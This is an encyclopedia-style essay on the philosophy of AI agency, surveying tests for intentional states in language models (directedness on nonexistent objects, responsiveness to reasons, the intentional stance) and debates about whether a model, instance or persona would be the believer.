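# Tests for whether AI systems are intentional agents

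## Intentional states, agents and what a test for them can show

An intentional agent is a system that acts on its own beliefs and desires. For example, a woman acts as an intentional agent when she walks to the shop because she wants milk and believes the shop is open. A thermostat also senses and changes its surroundings, but on most accounts it is not an intentional agent. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it harder to say which systems qualify. They answer questions and give reasons for their answers, and they can now carry out long tasks when engineers connect them to tools. Describing what such a system "thinks" and "wants" is often the quickest way to predict what it will do next. Philosophers disagree about whether these descriptions are also true, and they have proposed several tests to decide.

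### Intentionality, intending and intensionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to stand for them. If a woman believes that a shop is open, her belief is about the shop, and its content is that the shop is open. Any state with this property is an intentional state, including beliefs, hopes, fears, desires and intentions. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does.

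Intending is only one of many intentional states. To intend to walk to the shop is to have settled on doing it. A man who fears that the shop has closed down is also in an intentional state, because his fear is about the shop, even though he isn't planning anything.

Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of sentences. A sentence is intensional if its truth can change when one name of a thing replaces another name of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who sees a planet she knows as Hesperus and doesn't know that it is also called Phosphorus. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is true, but "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false. "Ava sees Hesperus" stays true when the names are swapped. The sentence reporting Ava's belief is therefore intensional, while the belief itself has intentionality.

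### Beliefs, desires and grades of agency

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) takes his definitions from a long tradition in philosophy and computer science. A belief is a representation of what things are like. A desire is a representation of a state of things to bring about, or a ranking of such states. An intentional agent is an entity that can pursue goals on the basis of representations like these. A mismatch with the world makes a belief mistaken, but not a desire. If a woman goes out for milk believing the shop is open, and it is shut, her belief is false (a misrepresentation) and she ought to drop it, but the lack of milk at home doesn't make her desire for it mistaken.

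"Agent" has looser uses too. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, note that the word can cover anything that senses its environment and responds, thermostats included, and they separate out three more demanding grades:

- An intentional agent sets and pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. This asks slightly more than List does, since he requires no separate state that represents what to do.
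- A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own attitudes, as a smoker does who wishes that she did not want cigarettes.
- A rational agent can ask in addition whether its attitudes are justified, and can adopt principles as rules of conduct.

The dispute about AI systems mostly concerns the lowest grade, although noticing one's own mistake arguably takes some reflection already.

### Original and derived intentionality

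An OPEN sign in the shop's door is also about the shop, but only because shopkeepers and customers use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The woman's belief has original intentionality, because it is about the shop without anyone having to interpret it. If the sign is still up after closing time, it is false, but the shopkeeper is the one who made the mistake.

A chatbot's output seems at first to have only derived intentionality, since people wrote the training text and people interpret the output. *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) denies that the output has even literal meaning, because literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that language models cannot plausibly have. It grants that readers can still gain true beliefs and knowledge from the output. But the status of the output does not settle whether the system itself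 has intentionality, just as a diarist has beliefs even though the ink in the diary has only derived intentionality. A test has to determine whether anything inside the system, or in its conduct as a whole, has intentionality of its own.

Philosophers disagree about where original intentionality comes from. Some theories trace a state's content to whatever reliably causes it. Others, known as teleosemantic theories, trace it to the function for which evolution, or possibly training, selected the state.

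### Three views of what a belief is

On the representational view, believing that the shop is open means having an internal state with that content, which is updated by evidence and combines with desires to produce action. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy early in a conversation and the chatbot later leaves nuts out of a recipe. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss a case of this kind in *Where is the Mind?*. A representationalist may take the behaviour as a sign of belief, but will also look inside the system for a representation of the allergy and check whether it helped produce the recipe. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act.

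Interpretationism is a less demanding view, on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational, and crediting it with them, explains its behaviour well enough. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known source, defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. List uses the same method but does not adopt the definition. He takes the success of such explanations as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of physics with gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

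Other philosophers tie belief to consciousness. According to Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), John Searle held that genuine intentionality requires consciousness, and Uriah Kriegel grounds at least some forms of intentionality in conscious experience. On this sort of view, a state that functions as a belief is a belief only if it also feels like something to the system to represent the world that way. Shevlin counters that psychologists routinely explain people's behaviour by unconscious attitudes and motives, and explain insects' behaviour without first deciding whether insects are conscious. If the consciousness view is right, though, no experiment can establish that a language model has beliefs without a theory of which systems are conscious.

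In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers uses the terms quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leave open whether the states are real beliefs and desires. Even simple systems can have these quasi-states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers calling them "cheap" and giving a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. It is harder to say what else a system needs to be an intentional agent.

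### Four tests, and what passing one would prove

Philosophers have proposed at least four marks by which to recognise intentional states:

- They can be directed on things that do not exist, as a child's hope is directed on Father Christmas.
- A system that has them responds to reasons, changing what it thinks or does because of considerations that bear on the matter.
- Such a system is sensitive to meaning rather than form, so that a mere rewording of a question leaves its answer alone.
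- It can be wrong about the world, and can notice that it is wrong.

What a pass or a failure proves depends on whether the mark being tested for is necessary for intentional agency, sufficient for it, or only evidence of it. Suppose we want to know whether a neighbour can drive. Some way of perceiving the road is a necessary condition, because she cannot drive without it, though many people with excellent eyesight cannot drive either. Having just driven across town unaided is a sufficient condition, though she might be able to drive even if she had stayed at home. A driving licence, which is List's example, is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it is evidence. Relying on it gives a false positive for a licence holder who has forgotten how to drive, and a false negative for someone who drives well without a licence.

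A test for intentional states gives a false positive when a system without beliefs passes it, and a false negative when a system with beliefs fails it. Long and colleagues draw the same distinction for moral status. They warn that errors in both directions could do grave harm, and that we therefore can't simply err on the side of caution.

The classic false positive is Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that language models don't literally work this way, since they produce text that occurs nowhere in their training data. But milder versions of the problem are common. The training data may have included the test questions or similar ones, or a superficial pattern in the wording may happen to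 correlate with the right answer. A system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as, at best, defeasible evidence of competence, which further findings can overturn.

Passing a test can be weak evidence that a system has beliefs. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the probability that a system with beliefs would pass and the probability that a system without them would. Suppose, with invented figures, that these are 90% and 80%, and that the second is so high because the training text already contains good answers by human writers. A pass then multiplies the odds of belief by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so someone who started at 50% should move to about 53%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.2 and takes the same person down to 33%, so failing this test is stronger evidence than passing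 it. If only 5% of systems without beliefs could pass, a pass would take the person from 50% to about 95%. Good experiments therefore use new material, with answers that nobody has published.

The same result also carries different weight under each of the three views of belief. For an interpretationist, a long record of behaviour that only beliefs and desires explain well is enough to show that a system has them. A representationalist will treat the record as evidence but also want to examine the mechanism behind the behaviour. Someone who ties belief to consciousness may give the record no weight.

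### How language models work

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer transforms them using weights, which are numbers set by training. The values the network computes along the way are its activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from the activations, such as whether an input sentence is true.

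The transformer, the dominant design, has an attention mechanism that uses information from earlier tokens when processing later ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". The network outputs a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

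Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm goes through text and code, often trillions of words, and adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample conversations, and after that on reward, where people rank its responses and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. The training objective shapes what a model does but does not completely describe it. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding from the training objective that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason.

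In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed and only the text in its current context grows. An instance is one run of the model, made up of the weights and that text.

To make an agent, engineers put a model inside a larger program. The program searches the model's output for commands, such as a web search or an edit to a file, carries them out and adds the results to the context. One early design, ReAct, alternates between generating a plan and taking an action. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan held that a bare model does not "really" know anything because it only predicts sequences, but he allowed that the idea of a whole dialogue system having beliefs at least makes sense. He objected that simple chatbots cannot check facts about the world, such as whether a pot is full of water, by going to look. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he added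 that we need to be less cautious about the word "belief" as engineers give systems senses and the power to act.

### Which entity has the states

If a chatbot passed a test, it would still be unclear which entity had passed it. List attributes agency to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as in humans the agent is the person and not the brain. Excluding the computer still leaves several candidates.

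Chalmers looks for an entity that fits what users seem to be talking to, and according to Beckmann and Butlin, he sets five requirements for it. The entity must really process the inputs and produce the outputs, persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the ones we attribute to it, and form a single unified system. The model, meaning the architecture with its weights, fits these requirements poorly. It is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour differs greatly between contexts. A physical instance, meaning a particular piece of hardware running the model, fits no better, because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in different states, and each server handles many conversations at once.

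That leaves the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, relays Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on a retail website, which also runs on machines around the world. Because services sometimes switch models mid-conversation, Chalmers prefers the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

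Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make the steps part of one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also passes internal information forward. At the 101st token, Meta's Llama 3 70B draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. The count alone proves little, since plenty of mindless software passes large amounts of data forward. Their better argument is about what the links carry. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and steered the words towards it. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words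 but not that representation, and might end on "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds when the model changes, and prefer the virtual instance to the thread as the candidate for a mind.

They then add two candidates based on personas, which are stable, recognisable characters, such as the helpful assistant, that a model can adopt. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the stretch of one virtual instance in which a single persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a given persona, wherever that persona appears. A model can drop the assistant persona during a conversation. Chalmers uses the name "Aura" for the supposedly conscious character that many of his correspondents believe they have met. Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation with the open model Qwen 3 32B and altered only the stored activations from the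 model's own earlier turns, shifting them about 15% towards the assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model answered each time that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one that it was a language model. They call the result preliminary.

An invented 30-turn conversation shows how the candidates differ. Model A handles turns 1–10 in New York as the assistant and turns 11–20 in Texas as Aura. Model B handles turns 21–30 in California as the assistant again.

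| Candidate | Minds in the conversation |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Two, A and B, both shared with all their other conversations |
| Physical instance | Three, one per server, each also busy with other users |
| Virtual instance | Two, or three if a move to a new server starts a new instance |
| Thread | One |
| Instance-persona | Three |
| Model-persona | Three, each of which also turns up in other conversations |

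The meaning of a test result depends on which entity is taken to be the agent. If a model affirms a claim in one conversation and denies it in another, the contradiction counts against treating the model as a believer, but not against treating either instance as one. This affects every measurement that compares instances. If a chatbot abandons its values halfway through a conversation, the virtual instance looks incoherent, but on the instance-persona view one mind has replaced another.

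That reply risks making tests of coherence impossible to fail, because any system can count as coherent if we may add another mind whenever two answers conflict. Beckmann and Butlin guard against this by drawing the boundaries between minds from activations instead of answers. The evidence for such boundaries is still thin, since the only study to map the space of personas covered 275 roles in three fairly small open models. Beckmann and Butlin also admit another problem with their view. After a change of persona, the new character still has access to everything the old one stored, so it would be a mind that starts out already connected to another mind's memories.

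## Philosophical argument: directedness on things that do not exist

Looking, hoping and believing can all have objects that do not exist. A woman can look for a bakery that never existed, for example. Buying from a thing, sitting on it or eating it requires the thing to exist. One proposed test for intentional states is based on this difference. A system that searches for something that does not exist seems to do what no merely physical thing can do.

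### Brentano and the word "inexistence"

Brentano wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three theses in the passage: mental states are directed on things other than themselves, these things have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and all and only mental states have intentionality. The claim that only mental states have intentionality makes a test possible, because if it is true, a machine with intentionality of its own has mental states.

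"Inexistence" could mean existing in the mind or not existing. Many readers have taken it the second way, but Voltolini, in *What's in a (mental) picture*, argues that Brentano cannot have meant this. Brentano attributed inexistence to the object of every mental state, so it applies to Queen Elizabeth II when someone thinks of her as much as to an imaginary child of hers. Voltolini also argues that the object cannot be in the mind the way a bottle is in a fridge. Anything in the bottle is also in the fridge, but when Voltolini thinks of Turin, a pebble in a university courtyard there is not "in" his thought, even though Turin is.

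Brentano's view changed. In 1911 he wrote that a thinker must exist but the object of the thought need not, so thinking is perhaps only "quasi-relational".

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in the *Oxford Companion to the Mind*, argue that a mental state about something that does not exist is not directed on an idea in the thinker's mind. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond does not want the idea of one, since she already has that. They add that believing in Poseidon is different from believing in Santa Claus, although neither exists. A theory of directedness therefore has to explain how a state can be directed on one unreal thing and not on another.

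If Voltolini is right, directedness, which Brentano took to be the mark of the mental, covers both real and unreal objects. Unreal objects are still useful in tests because they cause nothing. A thermometer carries information about the temperature because its mercury rises and falls with it. No state of a machine can track a bakery that never existed in this way, so if the machine has a state about that bakery, something other than tracking must explain why the state is about it.

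### Chisholm's three marks

In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, turned Brentano's claim into one about sentences. He gave three marks, any one of which is enough to make a simple sentence intentional in his sense:

- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing it mentions exists, or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" can be true even if there are no honest men, while "Diogenes sits in his tub" requires a tub.
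- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause inside it is true, or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" leaves open whether there are any. "He succeeded in visiting India" does not leave open whether he went.
- The sentence is intensional, so substitution can fail, as it did with Ava and Hesperus. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman. But they did not know in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

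Chisholm held that we never need sentences with these marks to describe merely physical things, except perhaps to make some comparisons, such as that a lizard looks like a dragon. He thought that to describe belief, desire or perception, we need either such sentences or a special vocabulary that we use for nothing else.

Chisholm knew that people also describe machines in intentional terms. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" is intentional by his criteria, but we can replace it with a sentence about which keys someone presses and what the register then prints. Chisholm thought that nobody could do the same for a person. One proposal was to define the meaning of a speaker's word by the things he is willing to apply it to. Suppose Karl, a German speaker who believes in unicorns, thinks he sees one only once in his life, and the animal is a horse. The definition then implies, falsely,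 that he means horses by "Einhorn". We can repair it by requiring that Karl *believe* the animal to be a unicorn, but the definition then relies on belief, which it was supposed to help explain.

The marks do not reliably distinguish minds from other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" implies that Cicero did so, which means that reports of knowledge lack the first two marks. Plain reports of seeing a person lack all three. Yet substitution also fails in descriptions of what a compass indicates, although nobody thinks a compass has beliefs. A compass indicates where the North Pole is but not where polar bears live, even if the bears live at the Pole.

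Dennett and Haugeland call the move from minds to sentences about minds a "tactical retreat". It helps because people's sentences are publicly observable and logicians have good tools for analysing them. But it creates a further problem for testing a system, since a sentence gets the mark from its verb, whatever its subject. "The chatbot is looking for a paper" has the first mark, and so does "The vacuum cleaner is looking for a unicorn", even though the second sentence is false. We can use the marks to clarify what we would be claiming about a chatbot, but not to determine whether the claim is true.

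Chisholm's treatment of the cash register comes closer to a test of the system itself. We could try to replace the mental description of a system with a physical one and see whether anything is lost. For a language model, a physical replacement always exists in principle, because its weights and some arithmetic fix the probability of every next token. But if people are entirely physical, such a replacement exists in principle for them too. So its existence cannot show that a language model lacks beliefs unless it also shows that people lack them.

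### The missing goal

Fourteen years before Chisholm's book, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose in a way that covered machines, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. According to the abstract, they examined an object's output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and how this output relates to outside events that modify the object. The idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt, recounted in Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state of affairs and its goal. A homing torpedo, for example, uses the sound of a ship to correct its course.

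The philosophers Richard Taylor and Israel Scheffler objected that purpose cannot require feedback from the goal object, because that object may be missing. A woman who searches her bag for keys she left at the office is behaving purposefully, even though no signal from the keys guides her hand.

A defender of the feedback account could answer that the goal is a state of affairs, not an object. A thermostat set to 25 degrees in a house with a broken boiler keeps switching the heating on, although the house never reaches that temperature. This answer explains the search for missing keys, but it also implies that thermostats have goals that do not exist, which makes the test very easy to pass. Alternatively, the defender could say that the machine contains a description of the goal and compares its surroundings with it. The machine can then search for something that isn't there, but the defender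 has to explain what makes the internal description a description of keys, which is a question the feedback account was meant to avoid.

### Novels, maps and sugar lumps

Many mindless objects are about things that do not exist. A novel can be about a detective who never lived, and a map can show an island its maker invented. The usual response is that novels and maps have only derived intentionality.

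Dennett and Haugeland apply the distinction to a machine that looks familiar today, a computer loaded with an encyclopedia whose index has been turned into a question-answering system. The usual view is that this system is still a tool, and that its answers are about things only because of how we use it, even though naive users might feel that they were communicating with another person. Many people extend this view to a chess computer that has the goal of beating its opponent, and then to any machine that anyone could build. Dennett and Haugeland rightly call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". Being an artefact is a fact about how a machine came to exist, and it takes a further premise to conclude that the machine's states can never be about anything in their own right.

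U. T. Place and George Molnar argued that directedness can exist without anyone interpreting anything, because a disposition such as solubility is directed at an event that may never occur. A sugar lump in a sealed jar is soluble in water even if it never gets wet, and "This lump is soluble in water" does not imply that there is any water. If this counts as intentionality, then sugar has the property that Brentano took to be the mark of the mental.

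Chisholm considered a similar sentence, "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston", which is intentional by his criteria. To avoid this result, he replaced it with a sentence about what would happen if someone put the weapon in the right place. We could likewise say that the sugar would dissolve if someone put it in water. The replacement is not exact, because a sugar lump coated in wax would not dissolve in water, although it is still made of something soluble.

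I think a better answer is that nothing has gone wrong if the sugar never dissolves.

A woman who looks for a bakery that never existed has a false belief about her town, but a sugar lump that stays dry and never dissolves has made no mistake. Even being able to fall short of a standard doesn't make a thing about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart, which ought to pump blood and may fail to, but isn't about anything. Far too many things in nature point to something that never happens for this feature to identify an intentional agent by itself.

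### A search for a missing file

Suppose a tenant wants the signed copy of her lease and believes that it is on her computer under the name "lease_signed.pdf". Her landlord never returned a signed copy, so the file does not exist. She first runs a ten-line script that compares every file name on the computer with the one she typed and prints the location of any match, or "not found" if there is none. Then she gives the same job to an AI agent that can list folders, open files and read her email.

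"It is looking for a file that does not exist" sounds right for both, and the sentence has Chisholm's first mark both times. For the script, though, we lose nothing by replacing it with a description of how the script compares characters. To find out whether the agent's search is directed on the lease, we can change what is on the computer and see what it does:

| What is on the computer | The script | An agent whose search is directed on the lease |
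| --- | --- | --- |
| An empty file with the expected name | Prints its location | Opens it, rejects it and keeps looking |
| The signed lease, saved as "scan_0041.pdf" | Prints "not found" | Recognises it as the lease |
| An email in which the landlord refuses to sign | Prints "not found" | Tells the tenant that there may be no signed copy |

In the first two cases, the script follows the name, whereas the tenant cares about the document. In the last case, the script's output is correct, but the email played no part in producing it.

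A programmer could patch the script to handle each row, so no single row shows whether a search is directed on the lease. The patched script would still fail on the next case the programmer had not foreseen, such as a photograph of the lease in a chat message. For its search to be directed on the lease, the agent needs a state that stands for the lease whatever it is called, guides the agent's behaviour in cases nobody listed in advance, and combines with whatever else the agent learns. Success across enough cases would satisfy an interpretationist, but not a representationalist.

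It doesn't matter that the tenant set the goal. If a human assistant searched at her request, his search would still be directed on the lease. A more serious objection is that the word "lease" in the agent's context is about leases only because people use it that way. On this view, the agent's directedness comes from human writers, as the encyclopedia's does.

### Names that nobody has used before

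In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald looked for a case in which such borrowing is impossible. They first make the strongest case they can for the sceptic's view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, because a causal chain links it to the author's use of the name. They argue that a model's words can inherit their reference along similar chains, even in sentences nobody has written before.

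New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, state true facts about that person under a made-up name, and never reveal who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, the name cannot have inherited that reference from the training text.

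In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so no earlier text could refer to them. Lederman and Mahowald give no sample output for this task, but they cite experiments on related abilities and judge that the models could easily do it.

The argument for beliefs and intentions relies on a theory of names. On a standard theory, which the paper traces to Saul Kripke, a person who introduces a new name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If the theory applies to models, GPT-4 must have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Anyone who denies this has to find another human source for the reference, change the theory of names, or deny that the new name refers.

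Lederman and Mahowald consider four human sources:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training might have given its words their reference. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- The developers might have intended all of the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But then the same model would refer if one team built it as a chatbot, and not if another built it to measure the probability of sentences.
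- The user might have intended the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, Lederman and Mahowald think that the name would still refer.
- The reader might supply the reference. They consider this the most promising option, but it seems to give meaning to too much. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have said anything in English.

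Their answer about the user depends heavily on intuition. Someone who thinks of a model as a library may not share the intuition that a name produced by a machine fed with random text refers. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a bibliotechnist who says that the new names don't refer, while the rest of the text keeps its inherited meaning.

Another reply is that the name gets its reference from the words around it. "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" already refer, and "Marion Starlight" might be short for whoever fits the description. But the facts quoted above don't single out Robespierre. Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with him. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something besides those facts must make it so.

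That something could be a state of the model, so the question is partly empirical. Suppose we stopped GPT-4 after the description, asked who Marion Starlight was, and repeated this a hundred times from the same point. If it answered "Robespierre" every time, that would be some evidence that it had settled on him, though he might just be the most likely guess from the text. A mixture of Robespierre, Saint-Just and Couthon would suggest that it had not settled on anyone. Researchers could also look for a representation of Robespierre that was active before the description began, like the "rabbit" representation that was active before Claude wrote its rhyming line.

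Lederman and Mahowald argue that the new names refer and that this kind of reference requires intentions, so models probably have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in the opposite direction, that models lack intentions and so their outputs lack literal meaning. Both sides can accept the same link between meaning and intention, so accepting it doesn't settle which side is right. Lederman and Mahowald claim only "some evidence" that models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them. That seems about right, since the evidence is only as strong as one's confidence that "Marion Starlight" really refers.

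### Chatbots as fictional characters

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) offers an account on which the name need not refer. Mallory holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. People who talk with a chatbot play a game of make-believe in which a fictional character speaks and the text serves as a prop. An object can serve as a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose, as when an actor playing one of Caesar's assassins uses a banana as a dagger. On this account, a character coins a name for Robespierre within the fiction, but nobody actually coins one.

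Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to play a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with DOCTOR she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory finds this implausible. If the secretary had really believed DOCTOR was a person, she should also have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

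People can still learn about the real world through make-believe. We treat a pocket calculator as if it answered questions, and we learn sums from it because its outputs are reliably correct. Mallory explains learning from chatbots in the same way, and says that how far we should trust a chatbot depends on the details of the system.

Mallory's account explains how people can talk to chatbots sensibly without crediting them with minds, but it doesn't show that chatbots lack minds. He notes that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech means nothing. He limits the theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and allows that later systems might have intentions.

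Agents are harder for him to explain because the fictional character appears only when a person engages with the program. If an agent searches a computer unattended overnight, nobody is playing the game of make-believe, but the agent still opens some files and skips others. Make-believe may explain how the tenant reads the agent's report in the morning, but not why the agent opened the files it did.

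### Invented citations

Suppose a law student asks a chatbot for evidence that tired jurors remember less, and it cites a 2014 paper by Harlow and Pryce, "Sleep Debt and Juror Recall", that does not exist. Did the chatbot have a thought about a nonexistent paper, or did it produce text that was about nothing?

The fact that the paper doesn't exist cannot settle this question. Crane (2011), in *What is the Problem of Non-Existence?*, distinguishes reference, which is a relation to an existing thing, from aboutness, which does not require one. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced the name "Vulcan" for a planet between Mercury and the Sun, using much the same methods that had led him to Neptune. No such planet exists, so "Vulcan" refers to nothing, but Le Verrier was thinking about Vulcan just as he had thought about Neptune.

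Crane also distinguishes error from fiction. Le Verrier's case was error, because he supposed Vulcan existed, while novelists usually know their characters do not. The same invention can be fiction for one person and error for another. Three scientists once got a biography of a non-existent colleague, Isidore Nabi, into *American Men and Women of Science*. They knew he was invented, but a reader who trusted the entry would have been in error. Likewise, a student who goes to the library for the paper by Harlow and Pryce is thinking about a non-existent paper. Her thought can give the citation derived intentionality, making it about that paper even if the chatbot had no thought about anything.

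The chatbot might have something between a thought about one particular paper and no thought at all. Crane notes that he can want a glass of Burgundy without wanting any specific glass. Similarly, a model might have a state directed on some paper or other about tired jurors, and fill in whatever names and title sound likely. Running the model repeatedly on the same question would help distinguish these possibilities. If the authors and title changed every time but the topic stayed the same, the model's state was probably not directed on any particular paper before it wrote the citation.

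Once the citation is in the context, the model may treat the paper as real. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a model that is told about a professor named Lu and then states, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing this belief to the model can still be useful if it helps us predict that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. Attributing beliefs about Harlow and Pryce could be useful in the same way if the model went on to infer which journals might have published them or warned the student that a 2014 study could be out of date. If the model's answers to such questions constantly contradicted one another, attributing the beliefs to it would explain nothing.

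Such consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model can reread the citation each time it answers, and a system that only continued the text plausibly would also tend to answer consistently. Stronger evidence would come from measuring how models respond to things experimenters have invented, and from looking for internal signals that distinguish known names from unknown ones. A model that has such a signal and still presents the paper as real would differ from Le Verrier, who had no sign that Vulcan did not exist when he named it.

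## Philosophical argument: rationality and responding to reasons

Many philosophers hold that nothing can have beliefs and desires unless it responds to reasons much of the time, as a woman does when she goes for milk at eleven on Sunday because she has learned that the shop closes at noon. If they are right, one way to test whether a system has beliefs and desires is to treat it as rational and see how well we can then predict its behavior.

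### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains the method with a chess computer. Its human opponent could take any of three stances to predict its next move:

| Stance | How the opponent predicts the move | What can make the prediction fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Traces the electrical input through the machine by the laws of nature | In principle nothing, but the calculation would be hopelessly long |
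| Design | Follows the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job | A breakdown |
| Intentional | Works out the best move, assuming that the program is good at chess | A breakdown or a weakness in the program |

Even in 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for their own designers to predict from the program. An opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which takes three steps:

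1. Assume that the computer is rational, which here means only that its design is the best one for its goals.
2. Assign it the goals and information it ought to have, such as the goal of checkmate and the position of every piece.
3. Work out the most reasonable move given those goals and that information, and predict that the computer will make it.

If the opponent leaves her queen where the computer's bishop can take it for free, she should expect to lose it. If the computer makes some other move, she should first suspect that it has found a quicker checkmate, and only then that the program has a flaw. Dennett notes that we treat people the same way. When someone does something odd, we suppose he hasn't heard the news before we suppose he can't reason.

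We can use this method without knowing how a system works inside. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, because it ought to believe what is in front of its eyes and ought to want food and safety. We could predict the behavior of creatures on a distant planet in the same way, provided natural selection had adapted them to their environment.

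In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. The predictions come out the same, he wrote, whether we call its states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". By 1981 he had gone further. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote him as holding that any system the method predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". We can state interpretationism in this stronger form as a biconditional:

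A system has beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as rational and as having those beliefs and desires explains and predicts its behaviour well enough.

The "if" half makes success at interpretation sufficient for having beliefs, and the "only if" half makes it necessary. Some interpretationists add that having beliefs consists in being interpretable in this way. The biconditional alone doesn't imply this, just as having a heart wouldn't consist in having kidneys even if all and only animals with hearts had kidneys.

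### Why rationality comes first

Dennett starts from rationality because we can't use an agent's beliefs to predict its behavior without assuming that it is rational. Suppose a mouse believes that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. We can predict that it will avoid the left only if we assume that it puts the two beliefs together. Otherwise, it might draw any conclusion from them and so do anything.

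Evidence about a single belief also tends to be circular. Standing under a tree is evidence that a man believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett breaks the circle by assuming that people mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

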